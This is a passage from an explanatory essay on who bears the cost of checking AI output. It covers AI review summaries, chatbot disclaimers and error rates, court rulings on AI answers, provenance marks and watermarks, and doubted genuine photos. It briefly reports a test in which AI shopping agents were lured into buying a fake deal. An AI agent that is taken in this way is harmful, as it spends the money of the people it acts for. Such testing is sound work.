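In a preliminary draft, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that this method favours fakes. People paid to praise a heater they hardly know tend to write similar, general things, such as that it heats up quickly. Real customers mention more particular details, which the summary is likely to leave out. In their data, fake reviews mentioned an average of 0.40 of the topics in Amazon's summaries, compared with 0.21 for authentic reviews.

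After the summaries appeared, products with suspicious reviews rose by about 20% in Amazon's sales rankings, while products sold by Amazon itself fell by about 10%. The suspicious products may have risen for other reasons, and the researchers relied on a commercial website to identify most of them. But the explanation makes sense, and Amazon could improve the summaries fairly simply by leaving out reviews from suspicious accounts. Until then, the woman can use the summary to learn about common complaints and read a few one-star reviews for rare but serious ones, such as a plug that melted.

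She could also let an AI agent choose and buy the heater. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine AI models on 6,156 shopping trips that included an obviously fake offer. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. An agent could save her an evening of reading reviews, but she would first have to find out which agents are careful.

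## Chatbot answers that users are told to check

When a chatbot gives the woman a wrong answer about her tablets, nobody is trying to deceive her. The company would prefer the answer to be right, and a notice under the answer warns her that it may be wrong. But she can't tell from the notice whether this particular answer is wrong, so she still has to check.

### What the notice does

A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" tells the reader not to assume that the company has checked the chatbot's answer and takes responsibility for it, as a drug company does with the leaflet in a box of tablets. She can check the answer herself or take the risk. The company writes the notice once and shows it under millions of answers, while every reader who takes it seriously has to check her own answer. The terms of use often repeat the warning. OpenAI's terms state that "output may not always be accurate",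 according to the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

The same small-print notice appears under right and wrong answers, so it does little to make users suspicious of the wrong ones. People also get used to it, as they do to security warnings.

A chatbot's answer gives few hints about whether it is right. A friend who isn't sure of an answer will probably hesitate or say so. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) notes that AI responses are fluent and confident even when they are wrong, which makes errors hard for anyone to catch. Links make an answer look more reliable, because a person who cites a source has usually read it, but the source an AI cites may not support its claim. *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search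 results, regularly contain wrong information and facts that the cited pages don't support.

### How often the answers are wrong

Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10% of the time in tests from early 2026. They don't name the tests or explain how the testers counted mistakes, so the figure is only a rough guide. They also calculate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary. When Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults in March 2025, only 18% of their searches produced one, though the share may well have grown since.

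An error rate depends a lot on whether testers count claims or whole answers. Suppose an answer makes ten separate claims, and each has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. So about 10% of such answers contain an error, although only 1% of the claims are wrong. Someone who wants to find the error may have to check all ten claims.

Testers also have to decide whether a bad source counts as an error. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. About 20% had major problems with accuracy, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 45% had at least one significant problem of some kind, so the error rate could fairly be given as either 20% or 45%. Newer models probably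 do better, and news is a hard subject because the facts keep changing.

A bad source makes extra work for someone checking an answer, even when the claim is true. She opens the link, doesn't find the claim there, and has to look somewhere else.

### An hour of checking for two errors

Suppose the woman gets 20 answers a day, 10% of them contain an error, and each check takes three minutes. She would spend an hour a day checking them all and would find about two errors, if she missed none. At the average US wage used in the phishing example, each error found would cost her about $17 in time.

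The table shows what happens if the answers become more reliable but a check still takes three minutes.

| Answers with an error | Errors a day | Checking time per error found | Value of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 30 minutes | $17 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 hour | $35 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 5 hours | $173 |

If 10% of the answers are wrong, checking everything is worthwhile only if an error she misses would cost her more than $17 on average. A wrong opening time would probably cost less than that, but a wrong answer about her tablets could cost far more. If 1% are wrong, she would spend an hour each weekday checking and find one error a week. Most people would stop, and it would be hard to call them careless.

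She can save time by checking only the answers that matter. Five a day would take 15 minutes, at three minutes each. But she has to judge which ones matter before she knows what is wrong with them, and three minutes may not be enough to check the answer to a medical question.

### How many people check

In the surveys described earlier, people gave fairly reassuring accounts of their own checking, and a third said they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources.

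Tracking suggests that people click much less often than this. In Pew's data from March 2025, people clicked a link inside the AI summary on 1% of visits to a results page that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Searches that produce a summary tend to be longer questions, so the summary may not explain the whole difference.

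The surveys and the tracking measure different things. Someone who usually opens the sources for questions about her health may remember those occasions and forget the fifty times she looked up an actor's age. She may also check an answer by asking a pharmacist, which browser tracking would miss. Still, the figure would be well above 1% if people commonly checked summaries by opening the sources, so companies that count on links as a safeguard are relying on something people rarely use.

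### People who can't check for themselves

Checking is difficult for some people however much time they have. Dey and colleagues interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools such as ChatGPT, Be My AI and Seeing AI to read documents, identify objects and describe pictures. The woman with the tablets could compare the chatbot's answer with the leaflet in the box, but a blind woman may be using AI to read the leaflet.

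The people in the study were generally sceptical of what the tools told them. They found it easiest to check answers when they already knew something about the subject. One participant caught an error in a measurement task this way, although the answer gave no sign of uncertainty. The researchers point out that people are therefore least able to catch mistakes when they know least, which is often why they asked.

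Many dealt with this by using AI for small things, such as drafting emails, and asking a person about money, medicine or finding their way. That seems sensible, but they still have to spot failures and know in advance which questions will turn out to be serious. Reading the label on a jar, for example, can seem unimportant, but a mistake could harm someone with an allergy. A relative who reads the label can look again or say they are unsure, whereas an AI tool may give a wrong reading as confidently as a right one.

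Sometimes the software makes an answer difficult to check. One participant heard a screen reader read out the chatbot's answer but couldn't find the answer on the page to copy it. Someone who can't copy an answer will find it harder to search for its claims elsewhere.

The participants were experienced users, chosen partly for how often they used AI, so other blind people may find checking harder. The study doesn't measure how often the tools were wrong or how often people checked. Participants valued the independence the tools gave them and liked not having to ask their families for every small thing, and some preferred to keep private matters from people they knew, so taking the tools away would be a poor way to relieve them of checking.

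### A customer who trusted the airline's chatbot

Courts have begun to decide who has to check AI answers. An early case was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about applying later. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to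 refund the difference.

Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people, and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, rejected both arguments. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that the airline had not explained "why customers should have to double-check" one part of its site against another.

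Checking would have been very easy, since the right answer was one click away. Rivers still found it reasonable for Moffatt not to check, because a customer had no reason to think the linked page was more reliable than the chatbot. On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, and the airline said it would comply.

The ruling has limited reach. Small-claims decisions like this don't bind other courts, and Rivers didn't mention any warning on the chatbot. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant text, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether those terms protected it. A company with a clear warning and a better-prepared case might do better.

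### A journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, warnings did help the company. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI for defamation.

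Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. She gave three independent reasons, which Lambert (2025) sets out in *Defamation in the AI Age*.

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned him about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. He doubted the accusation from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
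- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its industry. He was also a public figure for this purpose, so he would have had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings counted against that.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him.

Riehl sat on the foundation's board, so he was much better placed than most people to find out whether someone had stolen from it. He also had more to go on than a general notice, because ChatGPT's replies, according to AEI, included warnings that it couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit was filed.

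Before the ruling, Walters argued that disclaimers shouldn't protect OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison is a good one when listeners believe the gossip, but in this case the only person who saw the claim didn't believe it.

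*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a commentary on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, harshly criticizes the lawsuit but notes that if disclaimers were enough to rule out defamation, there would be little point in suing over AI errors. It adds that OpenAI is so large that it largely sets the industry standard for care. A year later, Inforrm, a media-law blog, asked whether courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more.

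Neither Lambert nor Inforrm mentions an appeal. The ruling comes from one trial court, and Lambert thinks its facts are unlikely to recur. A harder case would involve many readers who believed a false statement and acted on it. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says in a lawsuit that customers left after reading in an AI summary that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River's lawsuit was still pending when Lambert wrote in October 2025.

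### Readers who see only the summary

The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), directly addressed the argument that users can check the answers. Its judgment in case 26 O 869/26 is dated 28 May 2026 and followed a hearing on 23 April, although news reports in June placed the decision in that month.

Two related publishing companies had asked the court to stop Google from showing false statements about them. In January, someone had searched for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions.

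Google argued that readers could see from the links that the overview summarised other people's websites. It said readers could compare the overview with those websites and generally knew not to trust AI blindly.

The court accepted that readers might be able to check the overview, but ruled that this didn't free Google from responsibility. German courts already take this view of newspaper headlines. A newspaper can be liable for a headline that makes a complete statement on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was also complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it. The court added that if everyone had to treat overviews as unreliable and check every link, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed.

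The links wouldn't have helped much, because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The first source, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers. A careful reader who found nothing about the shop there might have wondered whether she had missed something.

The court also took into account that Google can compare its own summary with the pages the summary is based on. A search engine can't investigate every website it lists, so German courts usually hold it responsible for their content only after someone points out an obvious violation. The publishers' lawyers had complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The people harmed by the error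 had to find it, document it and report it twice.

The court granted most of what the publishers wanted, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to ban two of the statements, one because the publishers hadn't shown it was false and the other because it didn't appear in the overviews.

The ruling is an interim injunction, a temporary order a court can make before a full trial. Google told The Decoder that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, and described the errors as specific and narrow (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*).

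A Berlin court took a different view within days. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes the 1 June decision, which concerned trademarks and unfair competition. The court found that users understand AI summaries as summaries of other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. Grünecker considers this closer to how AI search works. The two cases involved different areas of law, so they don't directly contradict each other, but Google can use the Berlin ruling in its appeal.

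### Why the rulings differ

| | Moffatt | Walters | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The user | The person the answer was about | The companies the answer was about |
| How the reader could check | Follow one link | Investigate, which took up to 90 minutes | Read the linked pages |
| Warnings | None mentioned | Several, some about this answer | None in the overview |
| Result | Airline pays C$812.02 | OpenAI wins | Google must stop, but plans to appeal |

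The courts differed most in the reader they had in mind. Cason considered a journalist who knew ChatGPT's faults and had read the warnings, while the Munich court considered ordinary people who glance at a search result. Most AI users probably fall in between, and the same person may be careful with one answer and hurried with the next.

The two courts could have reached different results even if they had agreed about disclaimers, because the complainants also wanted different things. The publishers wanted Google to stop, and under German law they didn't have to prove that it had been careless. Walters wanted damages, which required him to prove fault.

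It isn't clear how much a warning would have helped Google. The lack of one was part of the court's reasoning, so companies may respond by adding a notice to every summary. But the court's main point about checking was that a speaker remains responsible for a false statement even if the audience could check it. A notice doesn't address that point, and it is even less help to someone like Walters, who never saw the screen it appeared on.

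### The case for disclaimers

A disclaimer is honest because AI tools make mistakes. People are better off knowing this than believing that someone has checked every answer. It would be strange if admitting it left a company worse off than keeping quiet.

Useful tools will sometimes be wrong, however carefully people build them. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. Cason replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every mistake their large language models made, no matter how much care they took. Schneier and Sanders are willing to accept that some AI products would disappear if companies were held responsible for what their products say. The blind people whom Dey and colleagues interviewed might be less willing, since they would lose tools they use every day.

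These are good reasons to allow disclaimers, but weaker ones to let disclaimers replace a company's own checks. A company that warns its users can also compare its summaries with their sources or promptly correct reported errors.

More specific warnings would also be more useful. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to all 20 of the woman's answers. When ChatGPT warned Riehl that it couldn't open his link, he had reason to doubt that particular summary. Dey and colleagues similarly recommend that AI tools indicate low confidence in an answer in a form that screen readers can read out.

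Suppose a chatbot marked four of the woman's 20 answers as doubtful, and those four contained 80% of the errors. She could check them in 12 minutes and find 1.6 errors a day on average, compared with two if she spent an hour checking all 20. These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot might leave many of its mistakes unmarked. The 16 unmarked answers would still contain an error about every two and a half days, and she would be less likely to look for it. She would still need to ask the pharmacist any question about her tablets.

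## Provenance marks and who has to read them

A chatbot that flagged its own doubtful answers would save people some checking. Technology companies are trying something similar with pictures, video and audio by attaching information about an item's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people have changed it since. If the video of the mayor carried such a mark, the woman might not need to look for the city's announcement. But the mark would have to still be attached when the video reached her phone, and somebody would have to read it.

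### Signed metadata

Metadata is information, such as the date, stored in a file alongside the picture. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so it proves little. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for digitally signed metadata. The signed record is called a Content Credential.

- **Capture or generation.** A camera or AI tool records statements about the file, such as the time and whether AI made it.
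- **Hashing.** The software computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
- **Signing.** The software signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
- **Editing.** A program that supports the standard adds a signed record of its own changes. With other programs, the old record no longer matches the file.
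- **Upload and display.** A platform can check the signature, compute the hash again and show viewers a label. It can also throw the record away.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, in October 2023 a Leica became the first consumer camera to attach provenance marks to its photos. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Nikon and Canon cameras now attach them too.

A valid credential shows that a particular signer made the statements in it and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. If someone pointed a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the credential could correctly state that a camera had captured the footage. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that people still have to decide whether to trust the signer. They also warn that ordinary cameras without secure hardware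 can't provide high-confidence credentials offline.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that some of C2PA's supporters have oversold it. The standard leaves parts of a file outside the hash, so a validator won't notice changes there. C2PA's own explainer says that credentials don't judge whether information is true, but also that a badge tells users the content is "authentic and intact". Many people would take "authentic" to mean that the event really happened.

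A missing credential shows almost nothing. Most cameras don't create one, and a screenshot or an ordinary upload usually removes it.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses for its AI images. After a model generates an image, a second program, the encoder, changes the pixels too slightly for people to see. Later a decoder looks for traces of those changes, without needing the original image. It computes a score and reports a watermark if the score is above a threshold.

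Developers choose the threshold by running the decoder on images that have no watermark. A lower threshold catches more watermarks that compression or editing has damaged, but also flags more unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, or one in every thousand unmarked images.

A watermark detector's real false alarm rate can be higher than its target. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) used 100 unmarked images to set thresholds that should have flagged about 1% of such images. On 500 other images, a watermark called Tree-Ring had a false alarm rate of 1.7%, and some others came close to 3%. On a platform that receives a million genuine photos a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong labels daily, and 3% would mean 30,000.

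A detected watermark is strong evidence that a particular company's tool generated or edited the image, though people can sometimes forge one. If the detector finds nothing, the image may be genuine, it may come from a tool that doesn't add watermarks, or someone may have removed the mark. The European Broadcasting Union (2026) found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image when someone photographed it on a screen. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture.

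### Fingerprints

With fingerprinting, a provider computes a short code from a simplified version of each picture it generates and stores the code, without adding anything to the file. When someone submits a picture later, the provider computes its code and looks for a close match. Small edits barely change this code, but they completely change the hash in a Content Credential.

Nobody can strip a fingerprint from a file, because the provider keeps it in its own records. A match shows that the picture closely resembles one the provider has on record. Different pictures occasionally have similar fingerprints, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, which requires the provider to store more than the fingerprints. A picture with no match could still have come from another company's tool, or from the provider's own tool and then been heavily edited.

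### When no mark turns up

The woman learns little from a missing mark, as we can show with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let p be the share of pictures she sees that are AI-generated, m the share of AI-generated pictures that still carry a readable mark, and f the share of genuine pictures that wrongly test positive.

- If she finds a mark, the chance that the picture is AI-generated is pm / (pm + (1 − p)f).
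- If she finds no mark, the chance is p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) gives one measured value for m. It tested for SynthID around the launch of an OpenAI image model in April 2026, when the watermark was just starting to appear, and found it in 36 of 200 AI images (18%) and in none of 200 other images. Two hundred images are too few to show that false alarms never happen, so the table uses f = 0.1%. The table also assumes that 10% of the pictures she sees are AI-generated.

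| AI pictures with a readable mark (m) | Chance of AI if she finds a mark | Chance of AI if she finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 95% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 99% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.6% |

In the first row, finding a mark nearly settles the question, but finding none only lowers the chance from 10% to 8.4%. Even that small drop is probably too large for a deepfake, because someone who fakes a warning about tap water has good reason to remove the mark or use a tool that doesn't add one. If hardly any such fakes carry marks, her estimate should stay near 10% when she finds none.

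*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing credential can be grounds for suspicion only if nearly everything carries one. Suppose that 10% of pictures are AI-generated and that none of these carries a camera's credential. If 2% of genuine photos carry one, a missing credential raises the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 10% to only 10.2%. If 95% of genuine photos carried one, the chance would rise to 69%.

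### Which platforms keep and show the marks

Platforms could read the marks for their users, and several groups have tested whether they do. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in 2025 and again in 2026. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and looked for labels a day later.

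| Test | Uploads | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the tests used different AI tools, and the last one included only 8 to 17 uploads per platform. Many of the failures were avoidable, since 15 of the 17 files in the September test carried signals that free tools could read. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that in March some platforms didn't look for the kind of metadata Meta uses, and that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's.

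The people who made these uploads had left the marks in place. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 of other people's posts. Among the posts they found with search words such as "flood" and "war", only 14 of the 43 deepfakes they identified had a platform label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged unclear or apparently genuine carried an AI label, so platforms can sometimes catch what trained people miss.

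Some labels are easy to overlook. About 40% of those on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. Marks also tend to disappear when people pass a file on. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms tested removed the credential from an AI video. In the September test, watermarks often survived but most other signals didn't, and only TikTok consistently added its own label information to downloaded files. If the woman's brother saved the mayor's video from another platform and sent it to her, she might never learn it had been labeled.

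### What people do with a label

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 social media posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU and asked them whether the claims were true. Half the posts had AI images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims. Some participants saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI image, and some saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

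The labels helped people reject slightly more of the false claims that had AI images, 84.9% compared with 82.1% without labels. But people who saw labels were also less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false, with sensitivity (d′) falling from 0.47 to 0.41. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although a real photo of an old flood can accompany a false story about a new one.

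The extra belief in unlabelled posts resembles the implied truth effect, which researchers first found with fact-check warnings. When some items carry a warning, people assume the rest have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even after researchers explain which items get warnings. However, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested AI labels on written headlines. The effect therefore looks real but small for images, and may not apply to text. It matters most where platforms miss many fakes, because the unlabelled fakes gain credibility.

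People like labels but don't entirely trust them. About three quarters of the participants who saw labels in the experiment wanted them on real platforms. But 67% of the group with perfect labelling thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, when there were none. The researchers had told participants about the labels beforehand, so the experiment can't show how many people would notice one while scrolling. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite interviews with visually impaired people who had struggled with visual labels because of poor or inconsistent design.

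Noticing a label doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only said AI had made the content had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that warned of possible harm did more to discourage sharing, but someone has to judge the content before applying them, which a watermark can't do.

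### Two layers of marks in the EU

In June 2026, the European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's marking duties. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports the official conclusion that no single technique is yet effective, reliable, robust and interoperable at once. Providers that sign the Code therefore generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Fingerprinting, or keeping a log of outputs, is optional. Simpler rules apply to plain text, which has nowhere to store metadata.

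A credential can record a detailed history, but it disappears in a screenshot. A watermark holds less information but may survive, and it can contain a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the credential. The Code also asks providers to keep existing marks when their AI systems edit a file, as far as technically feasible, and to forbid users from deliberately removing them. Deployers that sign up to its labelling rules must put a visible label on deepfakes where people first see them, and the Code supplies a standard icon.

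Providers must also offer the public a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge. According to IPTC (2026), each detector recognises only certain marks, so the Code calls for providers to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. They could use a shared system that sends each query to the right detector, or put a readable "signpost" in the file showing which detector to use.

### A detector or another chore

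Until then, anyone checking a clip has to go from one company to the next. The EBU's 2026 overview lists separate public tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok, each for the company's own content. OpenAI's tool accepted images and audio but not video. To check the mayor's video, the woman would have to save it, make sure it was under each size limit and try at least three tools. She could stop if one found a mark, but if none did, she would know little more than before. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that its tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark. In that case she would still have to look at the water company's website, which might have settled the matter in two minutes.

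The tools are also unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 large providers. They could find no dedicated public detector for seven, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all of its own company's test images. According to EBU, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping, a common edit. General chatbots are a poor substitute. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that chatbots seldom disclosed that they couldn't recognise AI videos, although Google's Gemini identified Google's own images in all five tests.

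Public detectors are more useful to people who check things for others. A journalist can test a clip once and publish the result, and since July 2026 developers have been able to build OpenAI's checks into their own software. But forgers can also test a fake with a detector and keep altering it until the detector no longer finds the mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks, before companies open their detectors to everyone.

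For most people, using a detector is one more task, and one they start only if they already suspect something. A signpost would reduce several searches to one, but people who suspected nothing still wouldn't search.

### Checks that run by default

Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier research for assuming that a curious user starts each check. They expect decoders to examine most of what people share on the web, so they designed theirs to run quickly. If everyone who watched a clip with 160,000 views spent one minute testing it, the checks would take about 2,700 hours in total. A platform can instead test the clip once, when someone uploads it, and show everyone the result.

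The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* reports that YouTube applies labels whether or not creators disclose their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues saw a sharp rise in the share of labelled YouTube posts after the company introduced a new detection system in May 2026. Google has also put SynthID checks into Chrome, Search and Gemini. People therefore don't have to find a separate website, but in Gemini they still have to submit the picture and ask.

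A default check can also spread a mistake to everyone. Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after people complained that it was wrongly flagging their pictures. YouTube lets creators remove labels that come from its own detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Someone could also misuse labels deliberately, for example by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine video of the mayor so that it gets an AI label, then dismissing the video as fake. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers where in the picture the edits are, which would help those who look.

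They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results by default. The Decoder reports that only 20 of the 60 combinations of techniques they examined reached that standard, which requires a valid credential or a watermark that leads to one. This would prevent many wrong labels but leave more AI pictures unlabeled, and people may take those for genuine.

### Privacy and signed photographs

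Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from marking fakes to certifying genuine recordings. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice in the description of some videos with valid credentials. Certification could spare viewers a lot of checking, but it puts more of a burden on the people who take the pictures. A woman who films police beating a protester may want everyone to believe the video without letting the police find out who made it, but a credential can include the time, the place and the device. If her camera signs every picture with the same certificate, someone might also be able to link the protest video to her holiday photos.

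C2PA replies that credentials are optional and that its core standard doesn't require anyone to identify themselves. In one of its examples, a witness sends signed footage to a human rights organisation, which checks it, removes the details that could identify her and adds its own record of the edit. Microsoft has released a prototype meant to let people sign content anonymously or under a pseudonym while others can still verify it.

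These are good answers to the technical problem if camera makers adopt them and witnesses know how to use them. They are weaker against social pressure. C2PA says it doesn't want people to automatically trust unsigned pictures less, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust them. If nearly all genuine photos carried credentials, it would be reasonable to doubt photos without them, as in the example where the chance that a photo was AI-generated rose to 69%. A witness who had an old phone, or who had removed the credential for her own safety, would then need another way to convince people.

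## Having to prove that you are genuine

Like a witness with an unsigned video, other honest people have to overcome doubt. A tenant may have to show that her photo of a leak is real, and a student may have to show that she wrote her own essay. Someone who wants to open an account may first have to show that she isn't a program.

### Calling a true recording fake

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what dishonest people gain from the existence of deepfakes. Someone caught on video can say the video is fake, and some viewers will believe the denial. Chesney and Citron expected the excuse to work better as the public learned more about deepfakes.

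The same doubts can hurt honest people. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, so many AI videos were circulating that people thought a real video of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was fake. According to the New York Times, he posted another video to prove he was alive.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the excuse that a real report is fake in five experiments with 15,287 US adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real, embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no reply, while others saw an invented reply from the politician that called the report false or the video a deepfake. One version said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether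 they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the report was in writing, the two replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people opposing the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The replies even won over some supporters of the other party. They did much worse against video, where only one of four tests found a clear gain. That test used the reply blaming opponents and took place just after the November 2022 elections.

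Some of this dividend probably has little to do with deepfakes. In another experiment, calling a written report misinformation worked better than apologising, but not clearly better than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make.

The video results are reassuring but old. The experiments ended before today's video generators existed, so viewers may now be more willing to believe that a real clip is fake. The remarks were also fairly minor, and the politician's reply came immediately, which rarely happens in real life.

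In one experiment, a politician's claim brought only a small gain, and a fact-check rejecting the claim erased it. A reporter may need days to find the original file and other witnesses after a politician calls a recording fake in a single sentence. Newspapers will do that work for a senator's remark, but not for a tenant arguing over her deposit.

### Photographs in small disputes

In ordinary disputes, people often have to judge a photo without seeing the thing it shows. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photos of the kind people submit as evidence, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six AI image generators imitate each one. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

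They were right 64.8% of the time, leaving out the few images they were unsure about. They missed 34.6% of the synthetic images and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real ones. They rejected real receipts most often, 51.3% of the time, which fits Ferrara's prediction that employees will have to do more to prove that their expenses are genuine.

Suppose a shop receives 100 complaints with photos of broken mugs, and five of the photos are fake. A clerk with these error rates would catch about three of the fakes and reject about 34 honest customers. Each of those customers would then have to film the mug, post it back or give up on the refund. A real clerk would probably do better, because she could look up the order and the customer's earlier complaints. The participants had only the image, couldn't zoom in, and knew that some of the images might be fake.

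Tan and colleagues also tested four AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. None of them rejected any real photos, but on average they caught only 44% of the synthetic images, and 6% of those from the most convincing generator. These models would suit honest customers but do little to stop a careful cheat. By contrast, one of the newer models in the portrait test rejected almost a quarter of the real photographs. A shop choosing a model is therefore also choosing between more losses for itself and more trouble for its honest customers.

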